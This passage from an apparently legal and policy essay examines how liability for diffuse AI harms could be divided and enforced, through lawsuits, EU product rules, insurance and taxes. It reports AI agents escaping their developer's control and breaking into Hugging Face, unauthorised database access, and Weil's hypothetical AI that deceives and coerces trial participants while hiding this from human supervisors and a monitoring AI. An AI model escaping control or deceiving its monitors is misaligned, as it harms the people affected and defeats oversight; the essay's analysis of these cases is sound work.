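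The most achievable step is to keep better records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a "decision–action lineage", an auditable record that links the source data to the system's decision, its action and the effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. This would show which companies' systems took part in an event, but not whether the event would have happened without them.

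### Companions

A randomised experiment can supply the baseline for loneliness, because the people who give up the product show how lonely users would be without it. Zhao and colleagues ran such an experiment on AI assistants in general. To divide the harm among companies, researchers would have to repeat the experiment for each product and measure how the effect changes with hours of use.

Suppose three companion apps have 50, 30 and 20 million hours of use, and experiments show that an hour with the smallest app causes twice as much loneliness as an hour with either of the others. Its 20 million hours count as 40 million, which brings the total to 120 million and makes the shares about 42%, 25% and 33%. By hours alone, the smallest app's share would be 20%. This calculation also assumes that loneliness grows steadily with use and that the apps don't affect each other's users. If people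 become lonely only after many of their friends have started using companions, there is a threshold, and the choice of method matters again.

Sindell's problem hardly arises here, since most users know which app they used, but they cannot know whether they would have been lonely without it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a farmer's insecticide raises the neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. One neighbour catches a cold that costs $300. Two-thirds of such colds would have happened without the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is one-third, which suggests a payment of $100. If an app raised the rate of severe loneliness among its users from 20% to 30%, it would be responsible for a third of the cases, though nobody could identify which ones. Calculating a payment would still require putting a monetary value on loneliness.

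### Call centres

Nobody can ban chatbots in randomly chosen countries to measure their effect on call-centre jobs. The best available baseline is Revelio's comparison with other white-collar jobs, which doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of other kinds of cost-cutting. Dividing the whole 5.3% fall among AI companies would therefore charge them for jobs that would have disappeared anyway.

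A common unit is also hard to find. The most promising seems to be the number of customer contacts each company's software handles without human help. But if cheaper contacts lead banks to offer more of them, as Slok argues, many of those contacts would never have gone to a clerk.

The loss from a single closure is easier to divide. The call centre described earlier closes if any two of its three large clients leave. If all three switch to chatbots and its 1,000 clerks lose $3 million in total, no client is a but-for cause, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and each client's Shapley value is $1 million.

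Each client's $1 million then has to be divided again, because the client could not have switched without a supplier. If the client and the software firm were both indispensable, each owes $500,000 under the Shapley value. If the developer of the underlying model was also indispensable, each of the three owes about $333,000, and if the cloud company whose computers run the model was too, each of the four owes $250,000. The client's share falls by half between the first case and the last, although the client did the same thing in each. A court or legislature therefore has to decide which companies to count before anyone can calculate the shares.

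## What can existing liability law reach?

A court can divide responsibility for a harm only if someone has a legal right to sue over it. Courts can apply ordinary liability law to AI without a new statute, and claimants have already filed dozens of suits on that basis. But the law mostly deals with cases that have a few identifiable victims and wrongdoers, so it has gaps where a loss is small, purely financial or shared by everyone.

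### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Hugging Face would have a fairly conventional case over the July break-in because it knows whose system attacked it and what it spent on repairs. The main dispute would be whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

The Manila clerk's negligence claim would probably fail for lack of a duty of care. Courts generally don't make careless parties pay for *pure economic loss*, which is lost money without injury to the claimant's body or property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of households from their homes, so nearby businesses lost customers. The Supreme Court of California held that those businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. If a shop could claim,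 so could its suppliers and their suppliers, and the court saw no workable place to stop. The clerk's claim is weaker still, because a bank that deliberately replaces its support staff hasn't been careless.

A lonely user would have more trouble with causation. Claimants usually have to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. The companion app in the earlier example raises the rate of severe loneliness among its users from 20% to 30%, so it causes only a third of the cases. On these figures alone, every lonely user would lose and the company would pay nothing. If the rate rose to 45%, the app would have caused 25 of every 45 cases, or 56%. Every claimant could then win, including the 44% whose loneliness the app had not caused. Market-share liability would not help, because it deals with unidentified culprits.

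*Product liability* does not require proof of carelessness in some cases, but the claimant must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. Florida's suit against OpenAI, the first by a US state, uses two common tests for a defective design. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that its dangers outweigh its benefits. The office also alleges that OpenAI could have used a safer design and failed to warn people about the risks.

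All of this depends on a chatbot being a "product", since strict liability does not normally apply to services or ideas. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* calls this the most consequential part of Florida's case. In May 2025, in a suit against Character.AI, a company that makes AI companions, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction will be hard to apply to a chatbot whose design determines what it says.

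Even a claimant with a good case may have no reason to sue over a two-dollar loss, because a lawyer would cost more than that. A *class action*, which combines many people's claims, can solve this when everyone has lost money in the same way, for example through an identical overcharge. It works badly for claims that an app made people lonely, because the court would have to examine each user's family, friends and health to decide how the app had affected them.

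### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, even when people use it over the internet, which settles part of the American argument for EU courts. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A company that supplies a defective component can be liable alongside the company that built the finished product, so a model's developer may be liable for a fault in another firm's chatbot. If both are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from either.

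The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes

Suppose a teenager becomes depressed after months of using an AI companion, and a doctor confirms the diagnosis. The parents would still have to show that a defect in the product caused the depression. Under the directive, once they have presented a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its internal tests. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parents need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume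 it. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

This helps when nobody outside the company can trace the cause, but it helps less when nobody foresaw the harm, because a provider can usually escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. EU countries may remove that defence.

There is also some doubt about whether product liability covers bad advice. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a reader was hurt after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's highest court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is likewise not a product. A provider might argue that its chatbot's wrong answer is information, like the column, while a claimant would reply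 that the software producing the answer is defective.

The directive does not cover most societal-scale harm. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The clerk's lost wages therefore don't count, and neither does loneliness without a medical diagnosis. Only natural persons can claim, so a hospital whose network was shut down by an AI agent would have to sue under another law. Consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people, but each person must have suffered a kind of damage the directive lists.

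A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault under national law, which can include discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. These changes would have made existing claims easier to prove, but would not have given the clerk a new one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

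### When a government sues for the public

*Public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, is the part of existing law that best fits a diffuse harm. The early cases involved blocked roads and fouled rivers. A private person can usually sue only over a special injury, one different in kind from everyone else's. A city or an attorney general can sue without one and ask for *abatement*, which means making the defendant stop the nuisance or pay to clean it up.

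Ten Californian cities and counties used public nuisance law against three companies that had sold lead paint, ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams. Old paint was poisoning children in many homes, and it was almost impossible to find out which company had made the paint in each one. In 2014 a trial judge ordered the companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the hazard. An appeal court upheld most of the reasoning in 2017, because the companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing that it was dangerous. The cities and counties did not have to match each company with particular houses. But the court limited the fund to homes built before 1951, because there was too little evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use after that. The parties settled for $305 million in 2019, nearly two decades after the litigation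 began.

Oklahoma tried the same approach to opioid addiction and lost. In 2019 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards one year of treatment and other measures. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the order in 2021 by five votes to one. It held that selling a lawful product rarely violates a right held by the public as a whole, even if the product injures many individuals. It also found that the company had no control over its pills after selling them, so it could not abate the harm. The court was also concerned that a manufacturer could face such claims forever, whatever its share of the problem. Johnson & Johnson had supplied about 3% of the state's prescription opioids.

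The two courts mainly disagreed about what nuisance law is for. In California, knowingly promoting a dangerous use was enough for liability, while the Oklahoma judges thought that extending an old rule to a national drug problem was a job for the legislature. The Oklahoma view is very persuasive when a company has supplied 3% of a product and a judge is choosing which public health programmes it should fund.

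An AI provider that runs its own model can less easily argue that it has no control over its product once people are using it. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for all its users at once, whereas Johnson & Johnson could not alter pills it had already sold. The argument that no public right was violated is harder to answer, because a million lonely users may each have a private complaint without anyone having interfered with a right that belongs to the public.

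Business groups are still contesting the Californian approach. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*, a trial court allowed a nuisance claim over a lawful, commonly used product to go past the first stage. The Chamber asked an appeal court to reject the claim, but in January 2026 the court declined to review the trial court's decision immediately. The order suggests that nuisance suits over ordinary products can get past the first stage in California, where many AI companies are based, though this claim may still fail.

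### What the social media juries decided

Two juries reached verdicts in March 2026 on how social media affects young users, but only one had to decide what caused a particular person's harm.

In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman who had used social media since childhood sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube. She blamed features such as endless scrolling for her depression and anxiety. Meta argued that her problems came from a difficult home life. The jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a *substantial factor* in her harm. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

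In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The jury could therefore accept that the woman's home life had contributed and still hold the companies liable. This test is much easier for claimants to meet than the phrase "but-for causation" suggests, although in most Californian cases a factor isn't substantial if the same harm would have happened without it. The verdict concerned one woman, whose history the jurors heard in detail, so it doesn't show how much social media has harmed teenagers in general.

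New Mexico sued Meta under a consumer-protection law that allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. The jury found that Meta had violated the law in its handling of young users' safety, and the penalties came to $375 million. The jury did not have to find that Instagram or Facebook had injured any particular child. That makes consumer-protection law a powerful tool against a company whose effects are hard to trace, but the penalties depend on the number of violations rather than the amount of damage.

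Other states then settled with Meta in August. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that this consumer-protection approach won $942 million from Meta. A settlement of this kind leaves causation undecided.

### California's suit over the break-in

Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and other software. The California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, while Hilbert puts it at four and a half. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

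The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has obstructed his investigation. He says OpenAI misled the public with its assurances that it tested its models securely and monitored them well.

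Bonta makes two legal claims on this basis. The first is public nuisance, on the theory that the testing endangers the public and critical infrastructure. The second is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He is asking for abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. According to Boone, Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

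OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The company also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

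The first part of that reply is a weak defence, because an unsafe test is no safer when other companies run similar ones. The second part could matter more, because a judge may find little left to abate if OpenAI has already fixed the problem. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets too is partly an attempt to show that the danger continues.

This case avoids the biggest problem in the Oklahoma case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and had not sold them. But it raises the question of whether the risk of future attacks can itself interfere with a public right. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, while most Californians have only been put at risk and perhaps had to pay for extra security.

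The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the amount at stake depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If misleading a million Californian users counted as a million violations, it would be $2.5 billion. Neither figure is closely related to what people spent on protecting themselves. If Bonta wins, his main achievement would probably be a court order controlling how OpenAI tests its models.

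### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. The groups are the Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* described the suit as an attempt to block the companies from developing AI models.

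The plaintiffs in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* bring only one claim, under that law, and ask for an injunction, not money. They allege that the companies they are suing don't understand their most advanced systems, have no reliable way to control them, and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. They cite incidents at more than one company, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

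Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and leaders of OpenAI and SpaceX have given similar warnings, so the companies can hardly say that nobody foresaw the danger. But warning that AI as a whole may end in disaster is not an admission that any one company has acted unlawfully, and courts should be careful about punishing companies for speaking openly about risks.

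The groups also have to show that they have standing to sue. California's voters narrowed the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, so a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. Groups that already worked on AI or child safety may be able to meet it this way, as long as the expense isn't simply the cost of suing.

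The remedy is another obstacle. California courts can decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy, and an order to stop developing advanced AI would come close to that. A narrower order, such as one requiring independent checks before certain tests, would be easier for a judge to justify and supervise.

### Florida, the other states and the families

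Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, covers much more of what people worry about in ordinary use. It brings ten claims, including negligence, product liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance. The state alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide, and caused cognitive decline and behavioural addiction in teenagers. The state seeks damages (including punitive damages), civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, money to abate the nuisance, and an order limiting what OpenAI collects from children under 13. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported that the state also seeks to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors or developing models without guardrails from a third party.

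Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. They also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and humanlike to build dependency. Iowa adds a separate claim about testing autonomous agents.

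Besides pointing to its protections for children, OpenAI says that no system can be perfect and that it wants rules for the entire industry. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger guardrails. By offering them, it may also have shown that a safer design was possible, which claimants in design-defect cases usually have to prove. (Many courts won't accept later improvements as evidence of an earlier fault, to avoid discouraging companies from making them.)

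Most of the private suits are about one person. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, a single plaintiff's claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called the legal theories in an earlier case of this kind "untested".

A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the objection of a victim's widow. These are serious arguments, since a bookshop would not be liable if a murderer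 learned something from one of its books. But unlike a bookshop, ChatGPT holds a private conversation with each user.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits by several families, including one by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and was a defendant in some of the cases. The companies did not disclose the terms. The families avoided the risk of losing, but no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death, and other claimants got no precedent on that point.

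Some court rulings since then have favoured claimants. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that courts had refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Other rulings have only decided where cases will be heard. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California judge grouped a set of suits as OpenAI wanted, over two plaintiffs' objections. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court in September.

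### Could Congress stop these suits?

All of these suits rely at least partly on state law, which Congress can override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state's law by itself.

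In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when somebody else uses a model unlawfully. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them.

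The effect of a federal override of state law would depend on its wording. A ban on AI-specific state laws could leave most of these cases unaffected, because negligence, nuisance and consumer-protection laws apply to every industry. A rule limiting AI companies' liability for other people's unlawful use could weaken the claims over the Florida State University shooting. It would not obviously affect California's suit, because no outsider misused OpenAI's agents. An override without a federal replacement would leave more of the cost with victims, including those with strong, traceable claims.

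### Which suits would test responsibility for diffuse harm?

| Suit | Who allegedly produced the harm | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and family suits | One provider, sometimes with a user or gunman | Named victims |
| California v. OpenAI | One company testing its own agents | One hacked company, and anyone who pays for extra protection |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | Five companies, mostly through future conduct | Potentially everyone |
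| Florida's claims about addiction and cognitive decline | OpenAI, though other products may contribute | Many teenagers, each perhaps slightly |

The family suits are hard to prove, but courts are used to deciding whether one product helped to injure one person. Although a court would compensate only the plaintiffs, the suits could make chatbots safer for everybody if providers change their designs to avoid paying.

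Causation is easier to show in California's case, because nobody disputes whose agents broke into Hugging Face. The case is novel in the losses it claims. If Bonta persuades a court that a company creates a nuisance when it makes everyone else pay for protection, that principle could apply to other externalities with a single source. It would not help much with the fall in call-centre work, where no single company's conduct stands out as the cause.

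The nonprofits' case would test whether a court can act against a group of companies before a catastrophe. The nonprofits are not seeking money, so nobody has to divide responsibility for the harm among the companies. For the same reason, winning would not compensate anyone for existing losses.

Florida's claims about cognitive decline and addiction come closest to a real test. To win on them, the state would need evidence that ChatGPT impairs teenagers' thinking or makes them compulsively dependent on it, and some estimate of how they would have fared without it. OpenAI could blame phones, social media and rival chatbots for the harm. The lead-paint decision suggests that a California court might not require the state to link each teenager's harm to one product if the company had knowingly promoted a dangerous use. Florida's courts need not follow that decision, and a judge could avoid these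 questions by deciding the case on the claims about misleading advertisements or the deaths.

None of these suits is about lost jobs, so even a complete victory for every claimant would leave the Manila clerk's loss untouched.

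## How could providers be made to pay when harm is too large or too diffuse for lawsuits?

Winning a lawsuit does not help victims much if the damage is greater than everything the losing company owns. That could happen after a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design. For harms like lost work and loneliness, an AI company could probably afford its share of the damage, but nobody can prove what that share is.

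### When a company cannot pay for the damage

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that cannot fully pay the damages they owe, which lawyers call *judgment-proof*. Their victims are only partly compensated. The parties also have less reason to be careful, because they pay nothing for harm beyond the value of their assets.

Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages it owes. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. It could pay about 13% of a $1 trillion loss. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of such a loss from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution would save society $1 billion a year on average but save the company only $131 million, so the company would not spend $500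 million on it. As in the earlier precaution example, a company that bears only part of a loss takes too little care, but here a court cannot solve the problem by awarding higher damages, because the company could not pay them.

Shavell (2005) explains that a party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause also engages in the risky activity too often. For instance, a project might earn $300 million and carry a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss. Its expected cost to society would be $1 billion, but the company would expect to pay only $131 million of that, so it would go ahead. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because a catastrophe could also destroy the company's future profits, though the owners still cannot lose more than the company is worth.

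### Charging companies for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay earlier, after smaller accidents that they can afford. They would be strictly liable, as the owner of a pet tiger is today if it bites a neighbour, and would have to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' abilities were. If a system did modest harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add *punitive damages*, a payment on top of ordinary compensation, to reflect the expected cost of the catastrophe that did not happen.

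Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation would be $10 million. But a system that deceives its monitors might have done far more damage in a different job.

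Suppose the jury decides that deploying this system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $100 million. The court would add that to the $10 million award, so the company would pay $110 million. Weil assumes a 1 in 500 chance, which would add $2 billion, or $20 million for each participant.

A $100 million award gives the right incentive only if every deployment this risky leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, a company deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay $10 million on average, so the award would have to be $1 billion. If such risks hardly ever came to light through smaller accidents, the necessary award would be so large that the company couldn't pay that either.

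The extra payment is meant to deter. It gives the trial's participants far more than they lost, but victims of a later catastrophe get none of it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses putting part of the money into an AI safety fund instead.

Current US law is a serious obstacle, because courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary compensation. Weil's $2 billion is 200 times what the participants lost. Weil thinks state courts can change these rules but stresses the value of legislation, because companies would then know what to expect before the first accident.

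### Can courts judge a catastrophe that did not happen?

Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). By Weil's account, they think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate the most capable AI systems. They doubt it can deal with very large harms and worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. They also expect courts to adapt slowly and some developers to carry on regardless because they underestimate the danger.

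Weil answers that a statute could settle the rules in advance. Required insurance would help with reckless developers, because a company that dismissed the danger would still have to convince a more cautious insurer. On innovation, Weil repeats that governments can reward wider benefits separately. Weil argues that strict liability rewards companies for discovering new safety measures, whereas negligence law only requires them to adopt well-established ones.

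The harder question is who can estimate the risk. Weil points out that regulators need an estimate too, and need it before anything has gone wrong, while a jury would at least know how a particular system had failed and could hear from experts on both sides. Regulation therefore doesn't avoid the problem, but a regulator's estimate can often be much rougher. Requiring a company to protect its models from theft makes sense whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000. Under Weil's rule, the same difference changes the award from $2 billion to $100 million.

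*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because fear of lawsuits can discourage research into risks. Weil's punitive damages could make this worse. If a developer's own researchers estimated a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe, their report could cost the developer $2 billion in court. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to investigate and reduce the risks in advance.

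Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, shares Weil's concern about uninsurable risks but prefers a different remedy. Trout objects that punitive damages of this kind would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that signal a much larger risk may be hard to find, and courts' estimates of the larger risk would vary widely. Companies would be so unsure what to fix that they might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety improvements.

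Legislation could make up for the lack of precedent, though it could not override the Constitution. Weil's point that every policy needs a risk estimate partly answers the complaint that courts would be guessing. The unclear message to companies is a harder problem, because they can't know in advance which accidents a jury will treat as near misses.

### How much could insurance cover?

Requiring providers to carry insurance can deter harm and compensate victims. An insurer can charge more for a riskier model, or refuse to cover it, and victims can collect up to the policy's limit even if the provider goes bankrupt. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on the history of nuclear power and expects insurers to do some, but not all, of a regulator's work.

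Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that insurance may be too limited to cover an AI catastrophe. It warns that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to Sellers (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

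These warnings to investors show the difficulty with a strict insurance requirement, though they are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Under Weil's plan, a developer that could not buy enough insurance could deploy its model only if investors gave it enough capital to cover the risk itself. If the law required cover for a $1 trillion loss, hardly any developer could comply, and the requirement would amount to a ban. A lower requirement would leave victims or the state to bear any losses above it.

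### The state as insurer of last resort

Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which describes this arrangement, recommends a similar one for AI catastrophes. In return for promising to cover the largest losses, the government could demand better security, more transparency and a premium. Private layers of the same size would cover less than 1.4% of a $1 trillion loss, so they would have to be much larger for AI.

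According to Weil, van der Merwe and colleagues also suggest Price-Anderson as a possible model. Weil objects that it limits what a company has to pay, which in effect makes the company judgment-proof by design and leaves it little reason to prevent damage above the limit. Weil finds this more defensible for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of ever more capable AI. Price-Anderson is therefore a better model for compensating victims than for deterring developers.

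Governments may end up paying even without such a law. Trout notes that they cannot credibly promise to deny relief to disaster victims or to let a vital industry fail. A company that expects a rescue may take less care, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls *charity hazard*. The hazard arises only when the disaster is large enough to force the government to respond and the industry is important enough to save. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the hazard has limits. The companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds, but the government eventually got its money back. It could not expect repayment from a company bankrupted by the disaster.

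Trout would charge developers before any accident. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover losses from disasters that private insurers could not. If the estimated chance of a $1 trillion loss were 1 in 10,000, a fee matching the risk would be $100 million. That equals the punitive damages in the clinical-trial example, but the developer would pay it whether or not a near miss happened.

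The fee has to follow the risk closely to encourage care. For US nuclear plants, the government set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount. Trout observes that this gave operators no reason to be more careful once they had chosen the size of the plant. For AI, the government would instead base the fee on regular surveys of experts, including people at the companies that pay it.

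The survey would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert gives an opinion and also predicts what the other experts will say. The method pays more for opinions that are more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so their honest opinion is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. An expert who expects most of the others to be honest therefore does best by answering honestly. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. It would also ensure that most of the experts surveyed were independent.

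Trout would spend some of the money on safety research through *quadratic financing*, which favours projects with several backers. In its standard form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the square root of each contribution is 1,000 and the sum is 4,000, so the project receives 4,000², or $16 million, of which the government supplies $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing.

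The fee would deter risky training, and the government's promise would compensate victims. But Trout acknowledges that a government also couldn't pay damages if the catastrophe destroyed it, and that both mechanisms need more testing. Honest experts can also be wrong. If their estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fee for the same training run could range from $10 million to $1 billion.

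### What Weil thinks liability cannot reach

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that some problems need tools other than liability. Liability works badly for catastrophes that give no warning through smaller accidents. A developer may move to a country with weaker rules, and if it has few assets where the victims live, a court may be unable to collect damages. Officials care more about politics than about damages, so lawsuits have little influence on how governments use AI. Liability also doesn't produce enough safety research, because any company can use the results without paying for them.

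Some harms have no plausible defendant. A victim of AI-generated election misinformation is unlikely to have a legal claim. Weil also imagines Meta releasing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which puts more pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI then takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. Meta's decision contributed to the injury, but no court would make Meta pay.

Weil explains why lawsuits are a poor remedy for climate change too. A particular flood or heatwave is very hard to trace to particular emissions, but the amount each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the total risk is fairly clear, so governments can tax emissions by the tonne. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than climate damage, but AI risks to be harder to measure in advance. That seems right for a cyberattack. Lost work and loneliness are harder to deal with than either climate change or cyberattacks,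 because they are as diffuse as climate damage and have no measurable unit, like a tonne of carbon dioxide, that governments could tax.

### Taxing the activity

A *corrective tax* charges for an activity according to the harm it does to outsiders. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who described the idea in 1920. The tax requires no proof that a particular company injured a particular person. Faivre and Cen explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the ideal rate equals the cost that one more unit of the activity imposes on other people.

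Suppose each hour that people spend with AI companions costs their friends and families five cents in lost company. A tax of five cents an hour would make providers and users take that loss into account. If the true cost were one cent, the tax would discourage some use that does more good than harm. If it were 20 cents, the tax would cover only a quarter of the harm. An experiment could measure how much time friends and families lose, but not what that time is worth.

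Another weakness of a flat rate is that it would discourage use without rewarding safer design. A provider that redesigned its companion to encourage teenagers to ring their friends would still owe five cents for every hour. A lower rate for products that did well in experiments would fix this, but it would give companies a reason to design for the test. Faivre and Cen raise the same concern about tax exemptions based on safety benchmarks.

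In practice, a government would probably tax something that it can already count. Faivre and Cen compare several possibilities:

| What the government taxes | What escapes or gets caught by mistake | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI services, by price or by amount of text | Misses training, and systems that firms build for themselves | Deters use and raises revenue |
| Purchases of data-centre computing | May miss companies that own their data centres | Deters computing and raises revenue |
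| Electricity and water at data centres | Includes computing that has nothing to do with AI | Encourages efficiency and raises revenue |
| Profits above a set level | Treats harmful and harmless products alike | Raises revenue |

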